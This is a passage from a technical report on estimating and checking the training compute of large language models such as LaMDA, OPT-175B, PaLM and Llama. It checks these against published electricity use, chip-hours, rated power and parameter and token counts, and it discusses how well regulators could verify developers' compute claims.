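| Switch Transformer | 0.54 | 3.2 × 10²² to 9.6 × 10²² | Inside |
| Evolved Transformer search | 0.74 | 8.1 × 10²⁰ to 2.4 × 10²¹ | 20% above the top |
| GPT-3 | 1.10 | 3.5 × 10²³ to 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11% below the bottom |

Using rated power lowers both ends of the hours-known range by 26% to 46% for the TPU runs and raises them by 10% for GPT-3. It is therefore necessary to allow for actual power between half and twice the rated power. Switch Transformer drew 0.54 times the rated power, close to the lower limit.

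Typical measured power would be a better input than the rating. The four TPU v3 models averaged 283 watts per chip, with a standard deviation of 10%. The V100 averaged 325 watts in two models, with a standard deviation of 2%. An outsider who used 283 watts for each TPU v3 run would misjudge the chip-hours by at most 13%. This check is somewhat optimistic because the average comes from the same four runs, but it suggests that a public list of measured system power by chip could remove most of the factor of 4 that power contributes to the width.

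A chip that is more efficient on its data sheet can even be less efficient in practice. The data sheets imply that the V100 performs 1.5 times as many operations per joule as the TPU v3, but in the measured runs the TPU v3 performed twice as many as the V100. The study also compares an older Nvidia GPU, the P100, with the TPU v2 in training the same translation model, which took 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on either chip. At the PUE of Google's Iowa data center, eight P100s used 221 kilowatt-hours and eight TPU v2s used 40. An inspector who had only the electricity reading and guessed the wrong chip would have misestimated the compute by a factor of 5.5. The TPU v2 also reached 63% of its peak in this small run, slightly above the ranges' upper limit of 60%.

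### How independent Google's figures are

Google calculated the total training energy and compute for each of its own models from the same chip-hours. The five successes therefore show only that the measured speed and power of real runs fit the assumed limits. Checking the totals requires calculating compute separately, from the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives such a count for T5, which has 11 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens. One half of T5's network processes the input and the other generates the output. Each token passes through only one half, so the count uses 3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the usual 6. The result is 3.30 × 10²² FLOP. Google's figure of 4.05 × 10²² is 23% higher.

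The two figures measure slightly different things. OpenAI's count leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another. Google divided the operations its chips computed by the execution time, so its figure is closer to executed compute and would include any recomputation. A gap of 23% is unsurprising given these differences. OpenAI's count also lies inside both of T5's ranges, at a utilisation of 30%. T5 is therefore the only run in the 2021 study where the energy and hours are based on Google's measurements, the compute is based on parameters and tokens, and the two agree.

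### LaMDA: agreement by construction

Google's dialogue model LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters, shows how much can go wrong without an independent count. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, give 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP and 451 megawatt-hours for training the model on 1,024 TPU v3 chips over 57.7 days. Their calculations are

compute = 56.5% × 123 trillion FLOP/s × 1,024 chips × 57.7 days

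energy = 289 W × 1,024 chips × 57.7 days × 1.10

The 289-watt figure is Meena's power, which the team took from the 2021 study. LaMDA passes both checks. The range is 4.0 × 10²² to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP when the chip is known, and 1.3 × 10²³ to 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP when the hours are known. But neither result tests the totals, because both calculations use the same chip-days.

The paper's training settings suggest a higher total. Thoppilan and colleagues list three million training steps of 256,000 tokens each, or about 768 billion tokens. By the rule of 6, training on that many tokens would take 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. This is 78% more than the stated total and slightly more than 1,024 of these chips could have performed in 57.7 days at peak speed. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives lower figures of 674 billion tokens and 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, which would still require 88% utilisation,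 far above the highest published rates for large models.

At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, though it is not clear which. The training settings are also suspect because they list a smaller LaMDA model, with two billion parameters, as having trained for 501,000 steps on 64 chips in 1.5 days. By the same rule, the chips would have had to run at 1.5 times their peak speed.

Both token-based counts for the larger model also exceed the top of the range estimated when the chip is known, so even the electricity figure would have given an inspector reason for concern. An inspector who accepted the developer's FLOP total would have seen nothing unusual.

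### How far off indirect estimates were

Outsiders usually have no power measurements. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that most research on the carbon footprint of training still relies on calculated energy because data on the exact power are missing. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, estimates GPT-3's training energy this way. It assumes 311 hours of training at a power of at least 3,000 kilowatts, the rated power of 10,000 V100s. The result is 933 megawatt-hours, 28% less than the published figure. The estimate is lower because it assumes a higher speed, uses rated power, and leaves out cooling and other overhead, with each accounting for a similar share of the difference.

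Patterson and colleagues checked two public carbon calculators against emissions figures based on their own measurements. The ML Emissions Calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times those figures, with a geometric mean of 0.92. Green Algorithms' estimates were 0.91 to 2.42 times the figures, with a geometric mean of 1.48. The ML Emissions Calculator was therefore nearly right on average but could be wrong by almost a factor of two for a single run. Part of the error is unrelated to energy, because the calculators also estimate how clean the local electricity is, and the researchers had to choose the nearest available location for each data center.

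Faiz and colleagues later tested their own tool, LLMCarbon, on GPT-3, T5, GShard, Switch Transformer and a model from Meta. They report errors of −3.5% to +8.2% for LLMCarbon and overestimates of 69% to 132% for the ML Emissions Calculator, which they call mlco2. Patterson and colleagues had found much smaller errors for the same calculator on many of the same runs, so the two teams must have used different versions or inputs. Faiz and colleagues attribute the overestimates to the calculator's assumption that chips always run at peak speed and peak power. The power assumption cannot explain the GPT-3 overestimate, because the V100's rated power is lower than what the system drew.

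This test checked only LLMCarbon's estimate of the number of operations, so its small errors are less impressive than they look. The tool calculates FLOP from parameters and tokens, then converts them to energy and emissions, but the researchers supplied the measured speed, system power, PUE and carbon intensity from the 2021 study. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 0.3% more than the published FLOP, and LLMCarbon's error in emissions is also 0.3%. The two errors match equally closely for GShard, at 3.8%, and Switch Transformer, at 8.2%. They don't match for T5, where the formula gives 19% less than Google's total with the 500 billion tokens that Faiz and colleagues list, while the reported result is 2.2% less. An input of 600 billion tokens would explain the reported error.

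The agreement for the two mixtures of experts also depends on which parameters count as active. Faiz and colleagues use 7.41 billion for Switch Transformer, the size of what they treat as its dense base model. Patterson and colleagues give 1.5 billion, stating that the model activates 0.10% of its 1,500 billion parameters for each token. With the same two trillion tokens, 1.5 billion parameters would give 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a quarter of Google's total. When compute is estimated from parameters and tokens, the description of a mixture of experts can easily introduce a larger error than power or utilisation.

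### The architecture search that outsiders misread

The largest error reported in the 2021 study came from a misunderstanding of what Google had run. In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that the Evolved Transformer search emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Google's figure was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

The search took 979 million training steps across about 15,000 candidate models. The outside team assumed that each step trained a full-size model on eight P100 GPUs, at 0.00028 hours per step. In fact, Google had used a smaller model and an eighth of the text per step to save money. On a P100, such a step would have needed only one GPU for 0.00012 hours. The ratio is

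(8 × 0.00028) ÷ (1 × 0.00012) = 18.7

The estimate therefore assumed 2.19 million GPU-hours when about 117,000 would have been enough. It would have overstated energy use by the same factor of 18.7 even if the search had run on the same GPUs in an average American data center. The remaining factor of almost 5 came from Google's more efficient chips and data center. Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, concede that the necessary details were scattered across several sections of the original paper.

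An electricity reading would have exposed this misreading of the paper, even though it gives only a wide range for compute. Google's search used 7.5 megawatt-hours on TPU v2 chips, which sets a ceiling of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips drew half their rated power. A search 18.7 times as large would have taken about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, nearly seven times that ceiling.

### What Google published next

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) measured machine learning across Google during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. It accounted for 10% to 15% of the company's energy use each time, but 70% to 80% of its FLOP. One could therefore infer almost nothing about training compute from Google's total electricity use.

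Papers on individual models added measurements for the next chip, the TPU v4. *Primer* (2021), which reports another architecture search, gives a system power of 343 watts per chip, and *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large mixture of experts, gives 326 watts. *Astronomia ex machina* quotes Google's figure of 378.5 watts for PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. The highest figure is only 16% above the lowest, which supports using typical measured power for each chip.

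GLaM's training compute can be estimated from its electricity use and checked against its parameter and token counts. Training on 600 billion tokens used 456 megawatt-hours at a PUE of 1.11. Dividing by the PUE and by 326 watts per chip gives 1.26 million chip-hours. At the TPU v4's peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 20% to 60%, that is 2.5 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP. GLaM activates up to 95 billion parameters per token, so the rule of 6 gives about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range and implies a utilisation of 27%. GPT-3 needed slightly less compute but used 2.8 times as much electricity.

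PaLM is the strongest test among Google's models because its compute and chip-hours were derived separately. It trained on 780 billion tokens, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives its compute as 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the rule of 6. The chip-hours come from the length of the run, which used 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, including some downtime and repeated steps. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) puts the total at 8.4 million chip-hours. PaLM's compute corresponds to a utilisation of 30% and falls within the hours-known range of 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have fallen outside that range if Google had reported half or twice as much compute. At 378.5 watts per chip, the run used about 3,180 megawatt-hours before cooling and other overhead.

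## Meta's OPT-175B: restarts and an assumed training time

Google's chip-hours for PaLM include some downtime and repeated steps. The training time usually quoted for Meta's OPT-175B excludes these, although hardware failures interrupted the run about a hundred times. Meta trained the model from November 2021 to January 2022 as an open counterpart to GPT-3, with the same 175 billion parameters. The published energy figures for the run, 324 and 356 megawatt-hours, are both based on an assumed 34 days of training, but the run took about two months.

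### About a hundred restarts

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta used 992 A100 GPUs, which reached "up to" 147 trillion FLOP/s each, or 47% of peak. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the training, ran diagnostic tests, removed the faulty servers and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's progress. They removed more than 100 servers in total. *OPT* estimates another 70 or more automatic restarts, based on the difference between the number of servers removed and the number of manual restarts.

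OPT-175B's training restarted once every 530 to 600 GPU-days (one GPU working for one day), depending on the assumed length of the run. BLOOM lost one or two of its 384 GPUs a week, or one every 1,300 to 2,700 GPU-days. A talk on sam.onl (2026) lists 419 failures in 54 days on the roughly 16,000 H100s that trained Meta's later Llama 3 405B, or one every 2,060 GPU-days. The OPT cluster therefore failed three to four times as often for its size. Larger clusters still fail more often in total. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with a failure rate similar to Llama 3's would have a failure every 30 minutes.

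Training was also unstable. Several times the model's prediction error rose sharply, and the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint with smaller adjustments to the parameters. The GPUs had already used electricity on the discarded steps. Le Scao and colleagues note that BLOOM, which had only one such spike and recovered quickly, needed less human intervention.

### Where the 34 days come from

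Meta published a 114-page logbook of the run. *OPT 175B*, a page of notes on the logbook and related documents, dates the run from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, or 63 calendar days. Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper, has said it took 56 days, and the notes don't explain the one-week difference. They also cite a final update from Meta that gives a total of 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP and a slightly different number of GPUs, 1,024.

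Dividing that total by the highest reported speed gives the familiar training time:

4.30 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹² FLOP/s) = 2.95 million seconds, or 34.1 days

With 1,024 GPUs, the result is 33.1 days, which is probably why the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* say the run took 33 days. Both numbers fit an ideal run in which every GPU works at 147 trillion FLOP/s without interruption.

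*OPT 175B* compares this ideal time with the calendar time and concludes that the job was running for 51.7% to 58.9% of the period. The true share was probably higher, because the GPUs did not always reach their top speed. Zhang and colleagues mention that a software upgrade partway through made training faster.

### Useful and executed compute

The number of training tokens is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a collection of about 180 billion tokens, but they planned the training schedule over 300 billion, so the model saw the average text about 1.7 times. The rule of 6 gives

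useful compute ≈ 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3.0 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

An outsider who used the size of the collection instead would get 1.89 × 10²³, which is 40% too low.

Meta's total of 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP is 1.37 times the useful compute. The ratio would be 4/3 if the GPUs had repeated every forward pass to save memory, and a more detailed count accounts for the rest. The model's 96 layers, each with a width of 12,288, hold about 174 billion parameters. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, training them on 300 billion tokens takes 4.17 × 10²³ FLOP. Comparing tokens with one another adds 2.8% at the sequence length of 2,048, and the output layer, which turns the result into a prediction, adds another 0.3%. The sum is 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches Meta's total to three digits.

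This is good evidence that the run covered 300 billion tokens, since 180 billion would have given about 2.6 × 10²³. It also suggests that Meta calculated the total from the model's design and the token count, not from the running time. If so, the total excludes every step the team discarded and repeated.

### One calculation behind all the energy figures

Zhang and colleagues put the model's emissions at 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, with no energy, training time or grid intensity beside it. The number can be reconstructed from the ideal run:

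992 GPUs × 34 days × 24 hours = 809,472 GPU-hours

809,472 GPU-hours × 400 W = 324 MWh

324 MWh × 231 g per kWh = 75 tonnes

The 400 watts is the A100's rated power, and the grid intensity comes from the later papers on BLOOM. Meta has not confirmed this derivation, but it fits what is known. Luccioni and colleagues learned from the OPT team that the estimate left out PUE. Zhang and colleagues warn of a gap between "a theoretical carbon cost estimate that assumes no hardware failures" and one that covers a model's whole development.

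Other researchers passed the numbers on with small changes. Le Scao and colleagues list 324 megawatt-hours and 70 tonnes of emissions for OPT in a table where some values are inferred, although that much energy at 231 grams per kilowatt-hour gives 75 tonnes. Luccioni and colleagues repeat both figures and multiply the 70 tonnes by a PUE of 1.09 to get 76.3. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, say they "assume" 34 days, citing Meta's logs. They add a PUE of 1.1, which gives 356 megawatt-hours and 82 tonnes, or 137 tonnes with the average American grid. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on another open language model, combines the 324 megawatt-hours with the 82 tonnes and attributes both to the OPT paper, which gives only the 75 tonnes. The energy figures in all four papers are consistent with the same 809,472 GPU-hours, so their similarity should not be read as independent confirmation.

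The assumed time also distorts comparisons between models. Le Scao and colleagues conclude that BLOOM used slightly more energy than OPT, 433 megawatt-hours against 324. BLOOM's figure is based on GPU-hours covering nearly the whole calendar length of its run, including breakdowns. Counted the same way, OPT's 992 GPUs at 400 watts would have used 533 megawatt-hours in 56 days or 600 in 63. On that basis, OPT used 23% to 39% more energy than BLOOM, while doing a fifth less useful compute.

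Meta AI's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), says that OPT had one seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint. This comparison is more even, because Patterson and colleagues also calculated GPT-3's running time by dividing FLOP by speed. Excluding overhead, GPT-3's calculated energy use was 3.6 times OPT's, and a cleaner grid accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9 in carbon footprint.

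### Both ranges, for 34 days and for two months

The ranges below are new calculations from the published inputs. They assume 992 GPUs, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. The energy figures also assume a constant 400 watts per GPU. For comparison, the useful compute is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Assumed time | GPU-hours | MWh at the equipment | Chip-known range (FLOP) | Hours-known range (FLOP) | Utilisation |
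|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 days | 809,472 | 324 | 9.1 × 10²² to 1.09 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²³ to 5.5 × 10²³ | 35% |
| 56 days | 1,333,248 | 533 | 1.5 × 10²³ to 1.80 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²³ to 9.0 × 10²³ | 21% |
| 63 days | 1,499,904 | 600 | 1.7 × 10²³ to 2.02 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²³ to 1.01 × 10²⁴ | 19% |

OPT is comfortably inside both ranges for 34 days, but this result has no value as a test. If the 34 days come from the FLOP total, the number of GPUs and the length of the run cancel out, leaving a utilisation of

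(3.15 ÷ 4.30) × (147 ÷ 312) = 35%

The calendar dates are better evidence because they do not depend on a count of operations. By these dates, OPT is just inside the hours-known range if the run took 56 days and 6% below it if the run took 63, so whether it passes depends on the unexplained week. The assumed minimum utilisation of 20% leaves almost no margin for a run that loses this much time, even though the software could reach 34% or 35% when everything worked.

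The chip-known range holds for all three durations. It is wide enough to hold even if the running time is wrong by nearly a factor of two, so it cannot be used to detect such an error.

### What a meter would have shown

Meta has published no meter reading for the run, but Luccioni and colleagues' measurements of BLOOM's servers, which had the same type of GPU, allow a rough estimate of the energy used. BLOOM's servers drew about 450 watts per GPU during training and about 167 when idle. If OPT trained for 34 ideal days and its servers stood idle for the other 29, they would have used about 480 megawatt-hours. If they ran at full power for all 63 days, whether they were training slowly, repeating steps or completing new ones, they would have used about 676 megawatt-hours.

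Most events during the run fall between these extremes. Repeating lost steps for an hour wastes about 2.7 times as much electricity as waiting an hour for a repair.

| What the servers did | MWh | Useful FLOP per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for 34 days without interruption | 365 | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Trained for 34 days, idle for 29 | 480 | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Worked at full power for 63 days | 676 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |

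A verifier who knew only the total metered energy and assumed the efficiency of an uninterrupted run would overestimate the useful compute. The estimate would be 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP for 480 megawatt-hours and 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP for 676, which are 32% and 85% too high. Both errors exceed the 30% the European Commission allows in developers' own estimates, so an honest developer with an unreliable cluster could be suspected of understating its compute.

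The error grows if the meter also covers the rest of the project. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues estimate that downtime, smaller models and tests of individual design choices roughly doubled the total, which would raise it from 324 to 648 megawatt-hours. Running for 63 days at rated power would account for 600 of those. That leaves 48 for the smaller models, which together have 120 billion parameters. If Meta also trained these on 300 billion tokens, the training would have taken about 220 megawatt-hours even at the large model's ideal efficiency. The footnote's estimate therefore probably includes only part of the downtime.

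A dishonest developer could also use false claims of lost time to hide training compute. A cluster that trained at OPT's ideal pace for all 63 days could have performed 5.8 × 10²³ useful FLOP. Its operator could declare 3.15 × 10²³, attribute the difference to failures and use the remaining 2.7 × 10²³ to train a second model. Hourly power readings would help check a claim that the servers had stood idle, but they could not distinguish repeated steps from the training of another model.

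## Meta's Llama models: GPU-hours multiplied by rated power

Outsiders had to reconstruct OPT's training time from dates and a FLOP total. For its next language models, the Llama family, Meta published GPU-hours for each model, along with a formula for turning them into energy. Touvron and colleagues give the formula in the first LLaMA paper, from 2023:

energy = GPU-hours × GPU power × PUE

Meta calculated the training energy for each model by multiplying its GPU-hours by the A100's rated power of 400 watts and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1. Only the GPU-hours were specific to the training run. LLaMA-65B, the largest model, took 1,022,362 GPU-hours, which gives 449 megawatt-hours.

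### How the formula changed

Meta has kept the formula for every later generation but publishes less of it. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, list hours, watts and emissions, without an energy total. They write that their calculations leave out cooling and the rest of the server. Their emissions figure for the 70-billion-parameter model does include overhead, though, because it matches the first paper's PUE and grid intensity exactly:

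1,720,320 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW × 1.1 × 0.385 kg per kWh = 291.4 tonnes

Someone who took the text at its word and worked back from the emissions would get 757 megawatt-hours for the GPUs instead of 688.

For Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta switched to the H100, which is rated at 700 watts. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card, describes the power as "adjusted for power usage efficiency" but gives no PUE. Dividing the emissions by GPU-hours times 700 watts gives 414 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is the PUE multiplied by the grid intensity, and the two can't be separated. The card links to a methodology paper, the 2022 study by Patterson and colleagues, but that paper is about Google, as mrchrisadams pointed out in the Hugging Face thread *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*. The thread contains no reply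 from Meta.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and its *Llama 4* page still listed the model as the latest generation in August 2026. The model card has the same columns, and the same division gives 387 grams per kilowatt-hour. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores developers on disclosure, gives Meta zero points for Llama 4's compute because Meta doesn't report FLOP, and zero for its energy because Meta reports only watts.

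Only the first LLaMA paper estimates energy for the whole project, at 2,638 megawatt-hours. The four final models account for 29% of that. The paper reports that the project used 2,048 GPUs for about five months, but at 400 watts per GPU and a PUE of 1.1, that much energy would power them for only four months. Five months would have used about 3,290 megawatt-hours.

### Hours and compute for the largest models

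The table compares GPU-hours with useful compute. Meta states a FLOP total only for Llama 3.1 405B, so the other totals come from the rule of 6. The Llama 4 rows use active parameters and the H100's 16-bit peak. Both choices matter a great deal and are discussed again below. The ranges are this report's own calculations from Meta's inputs.

| Model | GPU-hours (millions) | Chip and assumed power | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Useful compute (FLOP) | Hours-known range (FLOP) | Utilisation |
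|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.02 | A100, 400 W | 65.2 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²³ to 6.9 × 10²³ | 48% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.72 | A100, 400 W | 70 | 2 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²³ to 1.16 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 | H100, 700 W | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 | H100, 700 W | 17 active | 40 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵ | 23% |
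| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 | H100, 700 W | 17 active | 22 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 26% |

All five models fall inside their ranges, but the first result is weak evidence. Touvron and colleagues report that their software processed about 380 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 1.4 trillion tokens take 1,023,000 GPU-hours, within 0.1% of the published number. The published number also equals 2,048 GPUs running for exactly 20.8 days, with no allowance for breakdowns, and Meta may have calculated it from the token count. If so, the hours and the compute were both calculated from the same token count, and the comparison tests only whether the reported speed was plausible.

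Llama 2 70B's GPU-hours equal 2,048 GPUs running for exactly 35 days. Touvron and colleagues don't give the number of GPUs, but the exact match suggests that someone multiplied a cluster size by a rounded duration. Even a rounded duration is better evidence than a speed, because it doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

The method fits the smaller models of the same generations less well. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of 6. Meta lists 1.46 million GPU-hours for it, enough for 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s at peak speed. Utilisation was therefore 14%, which puts the useful compute 31% below the bottom of the hours-known range. The rule leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which is a larger share of the total in a small model. A generous allowance for it adds 27% here and brings utilisation to about 18%, still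 under the assumed minimum. Without that allowance, Llama 3.1 70B, with 7.0 million GPU-hours, had a utilisation of 25%. Either the 8B model's software used the chips inefficiently or its GPU-hours include work beyond one pass through the data, and Meta has published nothing that would show which.

### Llama 3.1 405B worked through

This model is the best test in the series because Meta published all the pieces. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule of 6 reproduces the total:

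6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hours come from the model card. At the H100's 16-bit peak they set this ceiling:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Utilisation of 20% to 60% gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta's stated total corresponds to 35%. Dividing that total by the GPU-hours gives an average of 342 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Meta doesn't report this speed anywhere, so it probably didn't calculate the total from the hours or the hours from the total. The comparison would have failed if Meta had stated a total below 58% or above 173% of the one it gave.

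An inspector who knew only the chip model and the GPU-hours could have placed this run between the two legal thresholds with some confidence, even though the estimated range is wide. The GPUs would have had to average less than 9% of their peak speed to stay under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 91% to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California and New York.

### Why the reported speeds are higher

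Meta's technical report puts utilisation at 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training:

| GPUs | Sequence length (tokens) | Speed per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

At 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken 26.4 million GPU-hours, 4.4 million fewer than Meta lists. Recomputation explained much of the equivalent gap for BLOOM and OPT, but it can't explain this one, because Meta's engineers freed enough memory to train on sequences of 8,192 tokens without discarding activations.

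Interruptions account for part of the difference. Meta counted 466 in 54 days, 47 of them planned, and reports that the cluster spent more than 90% of that time on useful training. Even if interruptions caused all the lost time, each one took less than 17 minutes on average. If the useful share was close to 90% and the published GPU-hours include the lost time, it accounts for 2.9 million of them.

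Another part of the gap comes from what counts as an operation. Meta's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another, but its reported speeds probably include it. In the long-sequence stage, that work is comparable to everything the rule of 6 counts. If the 380 trillion FLOP/s excluded it, the chips would have been running at 64% to 90% of peak, unless short documents filled most of the long sequences. Such speeds are hard to believe, because the same cluster reached 41% on an easier task. In benchmark notes for the same model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than the rule gives. By Nvidia's count, the run needed 28.8 million GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP/s. The remaining 7% of the published hours is consistent with Meta's statement about effective training time.

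The two percentages are therefore compatible without assuming a failed or hidden run. The reported GPU-hours may still include other work. Meta extended the model to longer sequences using about 800 billion tokens, and its description suggests that these came after the 15.6 trillion. They would have added at least 1.4 million GPU-hours. Also, the listed speeds are all for batches of 16 million tokens, while Meta used smaller batches for the first 2.87 trillion tokens. The Llama 3.1 model card uses only the word "training", which could include post-training. These possible additions total more than the gap, and Meta's figures don't show how large each one was.

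Utilisation in steady running is the wrong figure for an outsider to multiply by total hours. Using 41% would have overstated this run's useful compute by 17%.

### Active parameters in Llama 4

Llama 4 was Meta's first generation of mixture-of-experts models. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's disclosures, describes Maverick as alternating ordinary dense layers with layers that contain 128 experts, which are parallel blocks of parameters. In each of these expert layers, a token passes through one shared expert and one of the 128. Maverick keeps all 400 billion parameters in memory but uses only 17 billion per token. Scout has 16 experts and 109 billion parameters, and also uses 17 billion per token.

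The rule of 6 counts only active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does the same when it compares open models. Using total parameters would give 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Scout and 5.3 × 10²⁵ for Maverick, wrongly putting both above the EU threshold.

According to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, another copy of Meta's card, pre-training took 5.0 million GPU-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. H100s running at their 16-bit peak could have performed 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in Maverick's hours. The FLOP count based on total parameters is six times that, and three times what the H100s could have performed even at their 8-bit peak. An inspector could therefore use the GPU-hours to reject that count without knowing anything about the model's design.

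Training speed also supports using the active parameter count. Scout processed 8.0 million tokens per GPU-hour and Maverick 9.2 million, although Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters. Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model trained on the same chip, processed about 2.1 million. *The Llama 4 Herd* makes a similar calculation for the two newer models and warns that the token counts are approximate and that training on images involves other work.

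Maverick's GPU-hours almost certainly omit some of the compute used for its training. Maverick was trained partly on the predictions of Behemoth, a much larger model with 288 billion active parameters. Producing such predictions takes a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. For all 22 trillion tokens, that would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times the compute of Maverick's own training and more than its GPUs could have done in those hours at their 16-bit peak. Meta says much of this work took place while Behemoth itself was training. A meter at the data center would still have recorded the energy used, and an inspector would have to decide which model to attribute it to.

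### What 8-bit training does to the peak

The H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the 16-bit peak used so far. In its announcement of Llama 4, Meta describes training in an 8-bit format but gives details only for Behemoth, so it isn't clear which format Scout and Maverick used. The choice decides whether they pass:

| Model | Useful compute (FLOP) | Range at 16-bit peak (FLOP) | Range at 8-bit peak (FLOP) | Utilisation at 8-bit peak |
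|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 11% |
| Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.02 × 10²⁵ | 13% |

With the 8-bit peak, Scout is 43% below the bottom of its range and Maverick is 34% below. Allowing for both peaks gives Scout a range of 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵, which includes the EU threshold.

A higher peak may not make training faster. Meta reports that Behemoth reached 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on 32,000 GPUs in 8-bit arithmetic, slightly less than the 400 trillion that Llama 3.1 405B reached in 16-bit. Behemoth's reported rate is just under 20% of the 8-bit peak, so the run was below the assumed minimum even before counting any interruptions. Behemoth also used twice as many GPUs as Llama 3.1 405B and had a different design, so the number format is only one of several differences. Still,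 the 20% to 60% range is based mostly on 16-bit training, and applying it unchanged to the 8-bit peak would overestimate compute for all three models.

Behemoth's total can't be tested because Meta never published its GPU-hours. With more than 30 trillion tokens, the rule of 6 gives about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A comment in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* also gives about 5 × 10²⁵. At the reported speed, that much compute would take about 37 million GPU-hours. The model was still in training when Meta announced it, and according to the notes *llama 4*, Meta abandoned it before release because it performed poorly. Metered electricity would include abandoned runs, whose compute appears in no model card.

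### What the energy figure adds

Meta calculated its energy figures by multiplying GPU-hours by rated power, so the Llama disclosures provide no evidence about actual power draw and test only the assumption about utilisation. For LLaMA-65B, even that test may not be independent.

The rated power is also unlikely to match the actual draw. BLOOM's servers drew more than the rating per GPU, while the GPUs alone can draw less. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the paper on another open model, applies Meta's formula but uses the roughly 340 watts per A100 that the model's developers observed, 15% less than the rating. Meta's engineers describe power swings of tens of megawatts across the data center when thousands of GPUs pause together. The only power limits specific to Meta's machines are in the Llama 2 paper, which gives caps of 400 watts per GPU on one cluster and 350 on the other. These caps don't cover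 the rest of the server.

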